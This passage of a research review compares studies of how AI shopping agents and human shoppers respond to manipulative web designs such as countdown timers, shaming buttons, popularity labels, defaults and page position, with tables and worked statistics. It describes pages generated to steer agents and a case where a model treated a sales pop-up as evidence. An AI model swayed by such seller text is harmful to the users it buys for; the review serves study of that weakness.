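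Cuvin and colleagues list 38% of the OpenAI agent's runs and 28% of the Anthropic agent's as failures, apparently meaning runs that reached neither the user's goal nor the designer's. Excluding these runs, roughly as Guo and colleagues excluded runs that never engaged with the pattern, the dark patterns worked in about 68% and 64% of the rest. Those rates are probably too high, because Guo and colleagues would have counted a run where the agent resisted the trick and then got lost as a success for the agent. A fair figure is between 42% and 68% for the OpenAI agent and between 47% and 64% for the Anthropic agent. Both ranges are above the 36% to 38% found for the same agents on the live sites, so the pages and tasks must account for at least part of the disagreement.

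The mix of tricks seems to explain little of the difference between the two studies' results. Cuvin and colleagues included 80 tasks with deadlines or scarcity claims and 80 with obstruction, where their agents did very badly. Guo and colleagues included neither kind. Removing all 160 tasks lowers the rate for GPT-5 only from 71% to 65%, and the rate for people from 31% to 30%.

A manipulation's specific design may matter more than its category. Guo and colleagues' agents rejected more than nine in ten offers that came with a false popularity claim, while such claims worked on Cuvin and colleagues' agents most of the time. The two teams probably used the same label for different designs, and a difference between the agents themselves is a less likely explanation.

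One difference between the studies is how much their instructions left to the agent's judgement. Guo and colleagues deliberately wrote tasks so specific that the agent should not need to ask anything. A typical one names a jacket, a colour and a size. The dark pattern is usually a separate offer, such as a protection plan that "99% of all customers" choose, with a button for declining. The agent can ignore the claim and still do exactly what it was told. Some of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks are more open. One asks the agent to buy "the best Air Fryer", and the dark pattern pushes a particular model. An agent with no other way of deciding which air fryer is best may treat the sales pitch as evidence, and it can't avoid that influence just by clicking a button to decline an offer.

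This would explain why agents do worse on the second kind of task, but not why people don't, since people had the same vague instructions and sales pitch. One guess is that people discount anything that looks like advertising because they have seen a lot of it, while agents take text on a page more or less at face value. Running the same agents, in the same scaffold, through both sets of tasks would check this directly, but none of the three teams did so.

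If the guess is roughly right, the two main results are compatible. Agents would do as well as people when the user's request is precise and the trick is a side offer with a visible way to refuse. They would do worse when the trick affects a choice the user left to them, or when it blocks the route they were following.

### Did the researchers build pages to fool agents?

Another possible explanation for the two-to-one gap is that Cuvin and colleagues' generated pages were designed to trick agents in particular. Their method gives some grounds for suspecting this. A model received a task, examples of documented dark patterns and an instruction to write code that would steer the visitor towards failure. An agent then tried the task, and its result fed back into the process so that the next version of the pattern could be harder. Patterns developed this way would exploit whatever agents are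 bad at, making a comparison with people unfair.

Cuvin and colleagues ran this loop only once, to avoid fitting the patterns to an agent's behaviour. The generator has no earlier attempt to learn from on a first pass, so little of the hardening that the method allows seems to have happened. Human reviewers then cut 1,990 candidate tasks to 600, removing patterns that didn't work properly, tasks that nobody could complete and near-duplicates. None of these criteria favours patterns that defeat agents.

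Unfair pages could explain the gap only if they were harder for agents than for people, because both faced the same pages through the same interface. A model that writes dark patterns could conceivably produce wording that is unusually effective on other models, and two of the agents in the test ran on the same Gemini models that wrote the pages. But those two did no worse than GPT-4o, which came from a different company and had the highest rate of all.

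The best evidence against the suspicion comes from the 100 tasks on real sites, whose designers were targeting human customers. There the patterns worked on agents 55% to 71% of the time and on people 33% of the time. The gap is a little narrower than on the generated pages, but every agent still fell for the patterns more often than people did.

The strength of this reply depends on how the researchers found those 100 tasks. They started from sites already known to contain dark patterns, many of them from Mathur and colleagues' crawl of shopping sites, and followed links up to three steps away. A classifier built on Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out pages that probably contained a dark pattern, and people checked them. An agent running on the same model then adapted stock tasks to fit each page. People checked again that each task was possible and that the page contained a dark pattern, and the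 researchers saved a copy of the site so every visitor would see the same thing.

The procedure therefore selected pages that a language model could recognise as manipulative. If this had any effect, it probably helped the agents, because tricks that models overlook would rarely have been included. However, agents often fall for tricks they recognise. The uneven mix of tricks is a more serious problem. Of the 100 tasks, 45 involve sneaking, mostly extra charges and items that the buyer must remove, while only four involve urgency, five obstruction and six social proof. An average across the tasks therefore reflects sneaking far more than urgency tricks such as countdown timers.

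The real sites also have no control versions, because the researchers couldn't remove the dark pattern from sites they didn't run. An agent that ended up with express shipping might have picked it anyway. But no agent picked it on the generated sites when the dark pattern was absent, so this is unlikely to explain more than a few cases on the real ones.

Testing on real sites largely answers the objection that the researchers rigged the pages against agents, but the results don't establish that agents are generally twice as likely as people to be manipulated. The percentages also don't describe ordinary shopping, because the sites came from lists of those known to use manipulative designs and each task led straight to the trick.

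### Four people out of twelve

Percentages for single dark patterns need more caution than the overall figures, particularly those from Tang and colleagues. Their 22 participants each did half the tasks alone, so only about 11 people faced each pattern alone. For the pre-ticked consent box, which they call a bad default, 33.3% of people working alone avoided the pattern, compared with 80% of those supervising. Only a split of 12 people alone and 10 supervising gives both percentages, so the 33.3% represents four people out of 12.

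A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of people, and *z* is 1.96, the value that corresponds to 95%:

```
p = 4/12 = 0.333     n = 12     z = 1.96

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                     = 0.374
margin = z × √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)      = 0.236

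range  = 0.374 − 0.236  to  0.374 + 0.236   =   14% to 61%
```

The result is consistent with the trick working on nearly everyone, but also with most people avoiding it. If two of the twelve people had happened to look at the box a moment longer, the headline figure would have been 50%.

A larger sample narrows the range, but slowly. Guo and colleagues' participants encountered the equivalent pattern 34 times and avoided it 15 times, or 44%. The same formula gives a range of about 29% to 61%. With nearly three times as much data, the lower end is considerably higher, but the upper end is unchanged.

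Tang and colleagues' results table gives a single tick, cross or pause for each agent and pattern. Language models don't behave identically every time, so a tick shows that an agent can avoid a trick, but not how often it does. Cuvin and colleagues had each agent try each task ten times for this reason.

The smaller experiment still helps explain why a trick succeeded. Its conclusions rest partly on interviews with participants and on the agents' written reasons, which are useful for this even when they can't show how often the trick succeeds. But when a single pattern scores 100% in one experiment and 90% in another, the difference is usually one or two people.

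### Similar scores, different mistakes

Guo and colleagues suggest that agents could sometimes stand in for human participants when researchers or regulators test a suspicious design. Using agents is cheap and avoids tricking real people. But agents and people can each fall for a third of all dark patterns and still fall for different ones, or for different reasons.

In Tang and colleagues' mock shop, 70% of people noticed and removed a second item that the site had slipped into the basket. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also noticed the duplicate but went to the checkout with both items. In other tasks, people assumed they had to register an account because sites normally require it. An agent hasn't spent years using such sites, so it would have to pick up that habit some other way. Guo and colleagues advise checking any result from agents against data from people, and their finding that the gap between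 the two varies with the kind of trick supports this advice.

### Pretend purchases and old models

Nobody in these experiments spent their own money. Tang and colleagues gave participants fictional personal details to type in. Guo and colleagues gave everyone a $15 gift card regardless of what they put in their baskets, and Cuvin and colleagues paid by the hour for tasks that took just under two minutes on average. A person with no money at stake may not bother to untick a $10 protection plan that she would refuse at home. If so, the experiments overstate how easily people are manipulated, and agents do worse relative to people than the results suggest.

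The bias could also run the other way. People who know they are in an experiment tend to pay attention, and one of Guo and colleagues' participants said that outside the study, they wouldn't have reacted to the pop-ups. The identity-theft experiment shows that dark patterns still work when people believe they will pay for the plan, but it doesn't show whether the patterns work better or worse than on pretend purchases.

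The agent figures go out of date because they are specific to the models and scaffolds tested. Every model in the three experiments dates from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Tang and colleagues warned that updates to Operator and Browser Use might change the weaknesses they had found. By contrast, the 28% to 33% for people will probably look much the same in five years.

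## Do countdown timers, scarcity notices and shaming work on agents?

An agent's lack of emotion should help it most against countdown timers, low-stock notices and shaming buttons, because all three are usually thought to work by alarming or embarrassing the customer. Experiments that showed people and agents the same pages only partly support this. Agents refused shaming offers about as reliably as people did. Urgency failed on every agent in one experiment, but in another it worked on agents two to four times as often as on people.

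The table shows how often each design worked. Tang and colleagues built the mock sites, Guo and colleagues altered the live ones, and Cuvin and colleagues used the generated ones.

| Design | Pages | Worked on people | Worked on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown timer | Mock sites | 0% | None of six |
| Low-stock notice | Mock sites | 9% | None of six |
| Shaming | Mock sites | 0% | None of six |
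| Shaming | Live sites | 14.7% | 2.9% to 17.1% |
| Urgency and scarcity together | Generated sites | 22.7% | 50.0% to 87.5% |

The live sites included no urgency or scarcity designs. The generated sites included shaming, but Cuvin and colleagues count it under misdirection and give no separate figure. Their best agents on urgency were Browser Use with o3 and Magnitude with Claude Sonnet 4, both at 50%, and the worst was Gemini 2.5 Pro in the plain scaffold.

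### Paperclips and air fryers

The perfect scores on the mock sites are weaker evidence of resistance than they seem. In the timer test, the task was to buy a set of paperclips, and one product's description had a countdown. In the scarcity test, the product was staples, and the notice read "Only 2 items left in stock". Choosing any product without the countdown or notice counted as a pass, even if the buyer would have chosen that product anyway.

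Tang and colleagues report that their agents often took the first or the cheapest option. If the countdown was on some other product, agents with that habit would all pass, so six passes would be little more informative than one. The test can also wrongly count people as manipulated, such as a person who chose the staples with the low-stock notice because they were good value.

Cuvin and colleagues' result is harder to attribute to other causes. Their agents never ended up with the designer's preferred outcome on the control pages, so the urgency notices must have caused most of the failures.

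Both results could still be right. An agent sent to buy paperclips can decide by price, whereas one sent to buy "the best Air Fryer" may have little to go on except the sales pitch. In one of Cuvin and colleagues' air fryer tasks, both machines cost $882.90, so price couldn't settle the choice. (An agent that picks the wrong machine there counts as manipulated, although it has not overspent.)

### A deadline as a piece of information

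Urgency notices can work by alarming buyers into acting before they think, or by giving them information that they calmly believe and act on. Nothing in these experiments suggests that language models become alarmed, so agents are more likely to act on the notices as information.

A buyer who believes a notice may hurry to avoid paying more or missing out. The buyer may also take the notice as evidence of quality, since a product that is selling out is presumably good. Urgency should make little difference to an agent told to buy something now, because it will reach the checkout within a few steps anyway, and a deadline on one air fryer is no reason to choose that one over another. So if a notice changes which product the agent buys, the agent has probably taken it as evidence of quality.

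Cuvin and colleagues describe a case in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had to buy the best air fryer and a pop-up announced "Buy Air Fryer B. Item Soon Gone Forever!" above a button reading "SECURE IT NOW!". When the model was allowed only 256 tokens (words or parts of words) for reasoning, it dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought a different fryer. With about 16,000 tokens, it also closed the pop-up, but when choosing a fryer it recalled the promotional language, reasoned that "it could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product", and bought Air Fryer B.

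The order of events is evidence against hurry as the explanation. The model had already declined to act on the pop-up and had time to compare the two machines. The sales message affected its decision later, as one more fact about the product. This is only one example, and a model's written reasons may not be its real ones, so it shows how a sales message could influence a model as information, but not how often that happens.

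In a much larger experiment, reported in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models text descriptions of two products, with no clock, pop-up or checkout, and asked which they would recommend to a customer. The products had the same price, rating and specifications, but one description also included a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock." The researchers then raised the price of that product until the model chose it only half the time. If that happened at $110 for headphones that would otherwise cost $100, the sentence was worth a premium of 10%.

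At equal prices, the scarcity notice swayed agents more often than a favourably worded return rate ("9 out of 10 buyers keep it" instead of "1 out of 10 buyers returns it"). But agents accepted a smaller price premium for the scarcity notice than for the return-rate wording, which could help explain why urgency worked on the air fryers but failed on the paperclips, where agents could decide by price.

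Some scarcity wording doesn't involve a deadline. "Limited edition", a cue that Cherep and colleagues tested, mainly suggests that a product is special.

Agents can also act as if they were in a hurry without time pressure. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents shopped according to a value such as frugality or tradition. When products had discount or bestseller badges, GPT-4o finished in 2.6 steps on average, compared with 5.86 without them. Agents based on DeepSeek and Claude models also took fewer steps. The agents tended to stop searching once they found an item they could justify, and a badge presumably makes an item easier to justify. A shopper who feels rushed would also stop early, so a short search alone doesn't show what caused it.

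People don't always take scarcity as a reason to buy, either. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, found that when people had little information about a product, scarcity made them more cautious about letting an agent buy it.

### What a ticking clock is to an agent

An agent sees a countdown timer as a still number in each snapshot of the page, whereas a person watches it tick. If the timer reads 04:52 in one snapshot and 04:31 in the next, 21 seconds went to producing the reply, carrying out the action and loading the page. The model can work out how much time has passed only by comparing the two numbers, and only if the earlier one is still in its prompt.

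The lack of movement probably weakens the timer's effect, but it may also make a fake timer harder to detect. A person who stays on the page may see the clock reach zero and start again. An agent can notice this only if it compares snapshots taken before and after the reset, and an agent trying to finish a purchase has little reason to wait and check.

Even a genuine deadline may not change a model's behaviour unless the model is reminded of it repeatedly. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract. One agent played the manager and the other the candidate, and they had four, five or six minutes to agree on matters such as salary, signing bonus and holidays. Neither had a clock. The researchers deducted time for each message as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute.

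When GPT-5.1-chat-latest learned the time limit only at the start, 4% of its negotiations ended in a deal. That rose to 32% when each message also came with the time left, such as "137 seconds left". The offers were about as generous as before, but the odds that an agent accepted one were more than six times higher. The same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes, so lack of negotiating skill doesn't explain the 4% rate.

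The researchers then replaced the countdown with the sentence "Deadline approaching-act with urgency", repeated at every turn. This message didn't state how much time was left, but it produced more deals than the countdown. The difference was statistically significant for the six-minute limit and for all three limits combined.

Sehgal and colleagues suggest that part of the model's difficulty is turning time pressure into a change of strategy, which may explain why the vaguer message works better. A model that reads "137 seconds left" still has to work out that it should stop haggling, whereas the vaguer message supplies that conclusion. That message is also partly an instruction, and developers train these models to follow instructions, so it may have worked more as a command than as information about the time.

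If the result carries over to shopping, the words "Hurry, order now" would influence an agent more than the countdown beside them. It may not, because the negotiators faced a real deadline and could gain by meeting it, while a shop's timer may be fake and serves the seller. The test of the worded reminder also used only one model, and there were no human negotiators for comparison.

Models also responded differently to the numeric countdown. It raised GPT-4.1's deal rate from 45% to 72%, but made almost no difference to the small open model Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made hardly any deals with or without it.

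Long reasoning creates a different problem when deadlines are real. GPT-5 produced about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per message and sent only about two and a half messages per negotiation. An agent like this could let a genuine five-minute offer expire while still deciding whether to take it.

### Why does shaming fail?

The mock-site test doesn't show that agents resist shaming because they can't be embarrassed, though that is the simplest explanation. The task was to cancel a subscription, and the shaming button, "Yes, I am cold-blooded", confirmed the cancellation, so the user's instruction already determined which button to press. Every human participant pressed it too, even though people can be embarrassed.

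Guo and colleagues' test is more informative. A buyer sent to a site by a user whose request did not mention news alerts might see a pop-up with two buttons, "Turn on news alerts" and "Alright, the world's changes have nothing to do with me". The template gave both buttons the same style, so the pressure came from the words.

People gave in to shaming in five of 34 encounters, Anthropic's agent in one of 35, and OpenAI's in six of 35. None of the differences between people and individual agents was statistically significant. If having no embarrassment helps agents resist shaming, the effect was too small to detect here.

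Another result from the same experiment suggests that shaming wording may have some effect on agents. When an offer had a more prominent "accept" button but no insult, people and four of the five agents declined every time, and OpenAI's agent declined 95% of the time. Both agents and people accepted shaming offers slightly more often than these. Price may also explain the difference, because the prominent offers often cost money while news alerts are free, and a buyer may see less reason to refuse something free.

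If the wording does account for some of the agents' failures, it is more likely because they take it literally than because it embarrasses them. An agent whose user asked for the cheapest option might hesitate to press "No thanks, I don't want to save money", an example from the warnings Cuvin and colleagues wrote for their agents. One test would be to show the same offer with a plain "No thanks" and see whether more agents declined, but none of the three teams reports such a test for shaming alone.

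The task probably explains most of the agents' success. An agent sent to buy a jacket has no reason to sign up for news alerts, even if the button for refusing them is insulting. Shaming might work better where the user's instructions leave a choice open, such as whether to insure a parcel, particularly if the insult includes what looks like a reason to accept.

The shaming in these experiments was also fairly mild. Guo and colleagues excluded extreme language to protect their participants. People have also had practice with ordinary shaming. One participant recognised "some moral pressure" in such messages but was used to it and could refuse. Emotion can also protect people. Tang and colleagues list aversion among the reasons their participants avoided dark patterns, and an agent that feels no aversion lacks that defence.

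### Avoiding a trick without noticing it

Agents that avoided these designs usually didn't mention them. Tang and colleagues searched the reasoning traces, the text that models write about their reasons, for any sign that the agent had recognised a manipulation. No agent showed one in more than six of the 16 tasks, and most did in only three or four. In one task, a bottle of melatonin gummies was advertised with the line "A small choice today for a healthier, happier you". GPT-4o bought a different bottle, giving the reason "Selecting the first item with a reasonable price".

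Tang and colleagues call this kind of avoidance brittle, because it depends on a shopping habit that happens to bypass the trick. But a trace that doesn't mention a timer is weak evidence that the model failed to recognise it, since a model could disregard a countdown without writing about it. The researchers also warn that traces may be explanations made up after the fact, and they got Operator's reasons by asking it after the task.

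People often avoid tricks by accident too. When Tang and colleagues classified the reasons for their participants' successes, personal preference, such as liking a brand or a product picture, came up 47 times, while recognising that the site was trying to deceive them came up 22 times. It is therefore too simple to say that people see through tricks while agents avoid them by accident.

New designs might still work on agents. If an agent avoids a timer because it buys the cheapest paperclips, its success depends on where the seller puts the timer and what the notice says. A message such as "Price rises to £12 in four minutes" makes the deadline part of the price information that the agent is looking for. A seller could also attach the notice to products that shoppers can't easily rank by price. Nobody has tested these changes on agents, but the air fryer case suggests that the second could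 work.

A better test would vary which product carries the notice. Buecheler and colleagues put each cue on either product equally often and listed the cued product first in half the trials, so a habit of choosing the first item can't be mistaken for resistance to the cue. Using the same method on a shopping site, with both precise and vague requests, would show whether an agent resists timers or just tends to buy something else.

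Warnings help against urgency more than against most other tricks. Cuvin and colleagues gave their agents a general description of dark patterns, which helped mainly against urgency and social proof. In another test, they warned agents about the specific kind of trick on the page, and urgency was less than a fifth as effective as before. This fits the information route, since an agent that treats a notice as evidence should discount it once it has reason to think the notice is false.

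But the second result follows partly from the test's design. The researchers assumed a perfect detector that always supplied the right warning, and the urgency warning was an instruction to pick any other item without such a notice, which gave away the answer. In a real shop, an agent following the same rule would also pass over the best product whenever it carried a true low-stock notice.

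## Do popularity labels, ratings and expert endorsements sway agents more than people?

Unlike a countdown, popularity labels, star ratings and expert endorsements are about the product itself, so an agent can use them to pick a good kettle. Agents seem to rely on ratings much more than people do. Whether labels sway agents more than people depends on which model runs the agent and on whether the products differ in any other way.

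### Seventeen models and thirty people

In the largest comparison, Cherep and colleagues had agents open two product pages and put the better product in the basket. They tested 17 models on 50 pairs of products in a simulated shop, and wrote ten lines of text to add under product titles. For each pair, they added each line to one product, then to the other, then to neither, which makes 1,500 set-ups per model. Thirty people recruited online split the same 1,500 set-ups, fifty each, and gave a short reason for each choice.

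| Type of cue | The two versions |
|---|---|
| Authority | Recommended by leading experts; top pick of the review site Wirecutter |
| Social proof | "This product is a best seller!"; bought by more than 50,000 customers |
| Scarcity | Available for the next hour only; a limited edition |
| Negative framing | A newer version exists; no returns |
| Incentive | Free shipping; buy one, get one free |

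The researchers counted a negative line on one product as a cue in favour of the other. Some of these lines also state terms of sale (free shipping, a free second item and a ban on returns), which a careful buyer should take into account.

Each effect is the gap, in percentage points, between how often the two products in a pair were chosen. An effect of 20 points means that the product with the advantage was chosen about 60% of the time and its rival about 40%. Some effects exceed 50 points because they measure this gap rather than the shift from an even chance. The table covers the unmatched condition, in which ratings and prices could both differ. It gives the size of the order effect but not its direction, because some models favoured the page they saw first and others the second.

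| Advantage | People | Median model | Range across models | Models with a larger effect than people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 5.0 | 48.8 | 2.9 to 81.2 | 16 of 17 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | 24.2 | −0.9 to 34.3 | 14 of 17 |
| Viewing order | 4.0 | 10.0 | 0.3 to 88.8 | 13 of 17 |
| Added cue | 9.9 | 8.8 | −4.0 to 37.2 | 8 of 17 |

For people, a cue turned an even split into roughly 55 to 45. That shift of about five points is between the 1.4 points that US nudge units achieve and the 8.7 points reported for nudges in academic journals.

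### Are agents more susceptible on every dimension?

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents' biases exceed people's "across all measured dimensions". Their results support this strongly for ratings and fairly well for price and order, but not for cues, which nine of the 17 models responded to less than people did.

The models vary widely. Claude Sonnet 4 moved 37.2 points in response to a cue, and five others moved between 24 and 31, but Llama 4 Maverick moved only 1.4 points and GPT-4.1 Nano 0.5. The human figure passes only the loosest conventional test of statistical significance, which implies a plausible range from just above zero to nearly 20 points. Many of the nine lower models, as well as GPT-5 at 13.4, are therefore hard to distinguish from people.

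The researchers also average the four effects for each model. The average is about 7 points for people and about 13 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lowest-scoring model. But one large bias can raise the average even when the others are small. Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to cues by only 0.7 points, and most of its score comes from a 35-point preference for whichever product it viewed second. Without this order effect, it averages about 6 points, compared with 8 for people.

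The evidence that agents are swayed more than people is strongest for ratings. The human effect of 5 points was not statistically significant, while o4 Mini's was 81 points, meaning that it chose the higher-rated product about nine times in ten. It is plausible that people also respond weakly to ratings outside the laboratory. In a field experiment on the furniture site Wayfair, which the researchers cite, an extra half star raised sales by about 5%. Agents also seemed to respond more to which product was ahead than to the size of its lead. For example, once one product was clearly cheaper, cutting its price further made little difference.

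### Why labels matter most between similar products

In the unmatched pairs, ratings could differ by up to ten points out of 100 and prices by up to 50%. Cherep and colleagues then chose new pairs with identical ratings, and finally changed the prices on those pages to match too. The cues generally had stronger effects with each step.

| Cue effect, in percentage points | Unmatched | Ratings matched | Ratings and prices matched |
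|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| Median of all 17 | 8.8 | 20.7 | 38.5 |

The researchers' explanation is that agents compare ratings first, turn to price if the ratings are equal, and use the label only if the prices are equal too. Consistent with this, Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose from 30 points to 93 once the ratings matched. Similarly, *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reports that agents watching one another revise their choices when their own confidence is low and their peers seem highly confident.

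But the same pattern would appear even if agents weighed everything at once. A standard model of choice, the logit, gives the chance of picking a labelled product as follows, where *p* is its chance without the label and *b* is the label's strength:

```
new chance = p·e^b / (1 − p + p·e^b)

Even contest, b = 1:
  50% → 73%                       gap between products: 46 points

One product otherwise wins 95% of the time, b = 1:
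  label on the favourite: 95% → 98%
  label on the underdog:   5% → 13%
  average for the labelled product: 55%     gap: about 11 points
```

The label is equally persuasive in both cases, but it rarely changes the choice when one option is already far ahead. GPT-5's effect could therefore jump from 13 points to 53 without the model becoming more suggestible. It probably gave labels considerable weight all along, but differences in ratings made that hard to see.

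This makes the comparison with people harder to interpret. A model that moves less than people in the unmatched condition, such as o3, may still be more responsive to labels when no other factor decides the choice. Nobody tested people on the matched pairs, so GPT-4o's 62 points can't be fairly compared with people's 9.9. People's cue effect might also grow with matched pairs, but it might grow less than the agents' did. Ratings and prices had little influence on people, and whatever did decide their choices, such as a product's look or brand, would still differ within each pair. A smaller increase would support the researchers' claim.

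A small check with three products instead of two gave similar results for six models. When ratings and prices could differ, cues had an effect of 5 to 25 points, compared with 74 to 98 points for having the highest rating.

### What a badge is worth in money

Labels that sway agents about equally often could cost users very different amounts. Buecheler and colleagues measured how much more agents would pay for a labelled product by gradually raising its price. With six kinds of cue, agents chose the labelled product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the premium they would pay ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, depending on the cue. On $100 headphones, that is a range of $1.60 to $21.40.

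In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested product tags on a fuller page. They gave three models a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and asked them to choose a good one for a typical person. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and added tags at random. The table shows how each change affects a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. It comes from the paper's October 2025 version, which revised one from that August.

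| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

A low-stock tag had no detectable effect on two of the models and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose the product. The penalty for "Sponsored" suggests that agents discount advertising a little, but a seller who pays for an advert usually also gets a better position and may still gain overall.

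The "Overall Pick" label was worth a price increase of 65% to 138%, far more than any cue in the headphone experiment. This is probably partly because the tasks differed. The two headphones were identical except for a sentence and the price, so a small premium stood out, whereas a page of eight different products gave agents much more than price to compare.

The screenshot experiments included no people, so they can't show whether agents follow badges more than people do. For price, past research on human shoppers allows a rough comparison. When a product with a small market share rose in price by 1%, the agents' purchases of it fell by about 1.6% to 2.2%, which Allouah and colleagues describe as broadly similar to estimates for people. In the two-product experiment, however, price affected two of the same models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, more than three times as much as it affected people.

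### Favouring a place on the page

A product's position on the page can affect an agent's choice as much as a badge does. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5% of the time if it was in the bottom right corner of the grid, and about five times as often if it was in the middle of the top row. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude the two middle columns and Gemini the right-hand side. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row increased its chance of being chosen about as much as halving its price.

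Product order still mattered when Allouah and colleagues repeated the test with a plain text list, so these preferences don't come from the way the models process images. Instructing the agents to ignore position made little difference in either format. Updating a model can change its preference, though. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top.

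In the two-product experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the page it viewed first about 94% of the time, almost regardless of ratings, prices and labels. Most of the other models leaned towards the second page, especially when the two products had the same ratings and prices. People's preference for the first page was too small to distinguish from chance. Other experiments have found stronger order effects in people, including an advantage of around 30% for the first of two items.

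Order effects are the clearest evidence here of poor judgement. An agent could have some reason to favour the top of a shop's search results, since a high place might reflect quality, but the order in which it reads two browser tabs has nothing to do with the products. Position may also help explain why agents sometimes miss the better option. When Allouah and colleagues offered products that were identical except for one rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated one 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so about 15% of the time.

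### Accepting the default

Shops also influence choices by suggesting an option or selecting one in advance. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, tested this with a game that psychologists had already given to people. Players choose between baskets containing unknown numbers of prizes, and each type of prize is worth a different number of points. Players lose points each time they check how many prizes of one type a basket contains, so they have to decide how much to find out before choosing.

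The game included several nudges. One offered a default basket at the start, which the player could accept or decline. Another suggested a basket and revealed its largest number for free. A third let the player look at one type of prize for one point instead of three. The researchers tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found them much more susceptible to the nudges than people were. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, did not remove the difference.

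But the players' earnings make "hypersensitive" look less like a defect. A random choice earned 150 points on average and ideal play about 184.

| Average points earned | No default offered | Default offered |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| o3-mini | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |

Four models earned exactly the same amount as one another with the default, as they would if they accepted it every time. They did at least as well as people, and GPT-4o Mini went from well below people's level to slightly above it, though the final difference was not statistically significant. The default was good advice because the game's designers always offered the basket with the most prizes in total. Shops choose their defaults by a different rule, so how well an agent does by accepting every default will depend on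 that rule.

### Why two experiments disagree about popularity claims

The experiments that gave people and agents the same manipulative pages produced opposite results for social proof.

| Pages | Claim worked on people | Claim worked on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues: live sites | 9.1% | 6.1% to 7.4% |
| Cuvin and colleagues: generated sites | 17.7% | 60.0% to 94.1% |

The samples from the live sites are small. People gave in to a popularity claim in three of 33 encounters, and each of the five agents gave in twice. On the real sites that Cuvin and colleagues saved, popularity claims worked on people 20% of the time, but only six tasks included such claims.

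One explanation is that the claims were attached to different things. Guo and colleagues attached theirs to extras the user hadn't asked for, such as a protection plan, so an extra's popularity had no bearing on the task and gave buyers little reason to accept it. The claim may still have persuaded a few buyers, since almost none accepted similar extras without one.

The generated pages seem to have used popularity claims to promote one product over another. Cuvin and colleagues say such claims bias an agent's choice through other people's apparent judgement. In their warning to agents, they recommend picking "any other item", which makes sense only if there are several items. An agent can treat a popularity claim as evidence when the task leaves the choice open. The two-product experiment left it open, and "This product is a best seller!" was among the three most effective cues.

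So the examples fit the explanation for agents, but they fit less well for people, who resisted the claims on both sets of pages. If the generated pages really offered two equally good products, people who ignored the claim would still pick the promoted one about half the time, but they picked it 17.7% of the time. Perhaps there were more products to choose from, or something else on the page counted against the promoted one. People may also have seen a loud popularity claim as a reason to avoid a product. That would be an important difference, because a claim that attracts agents would put people off.

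A simple experiment could test this explanation by attaching the same claim to a protection plan in one version of a page and to a competing product in another. Existing results already suggest that an agent's record of refusing "popular" extras is a poor predictor of how it will choose between products.

### When is following a label a mistake?

A person who knows nothing about air fryers might sensibly buy the best seller, and an agent that does the same hasn't necessarily been manipulated. The size of the cue effect isn't enough to tell whether it has. The largest effects in the two-product experiment occurred when ratings and prices were equal, which is also when following a label harms the user least. If the line about Wirecutter is true, it is a good way to break a tie.

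The problem is more serious when the label leads the agent to pay more or accept a worse product. An expert's recommendation might justify paying an extra $20, but it is harder to see why "A popular choice" would. The prices that Buecheler and colleagues measured are useful here, because a user can ask whether the label's information is worth that much. (Whether the label is genuine is a separate question.)

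Agents can also respond to an offer that is nearly useless to the buyer. "Buy one, get one free" is much more valuable on cookies than on durable goods such as mirrors or digital cameras, because a sensible buyer who needs only one should care about a second mainly for its resale value. With ratings and prices matched, the offer was worth 58 points for consumable goods and 49 for durable ones, so agents made only a small allowance for the difference.

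Ratings are probably the hardest case to judge, because they usually contain some information but may not contain much. Cherep and colleagues cite research finding that customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality, and one of their product pages had a rating of 70% based on two reviews. An agent that treats a small difference in ratings as nearly decisive is overconfident. But people's response of 5 points isn't obviously right either. A shopper who gives almost no weight to the opinions of thousands of previous buyers is ignoring evidence, and an agent might do better by using it. The agents in the screenshot experiments did at least give some weight to the number of reviews. Doubling it offset a price increase of 17% to 37%.

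The predictability of the agent's response is the stronger reason for concern. If a line of text reliably gets one model to choose a product, it will sway the agents of a large share of that model's users, so sellers have a strong incentive to add it. Human shoppers are unlikely to all share the same weakness to the same degree.

### Telling the agent what the user wants

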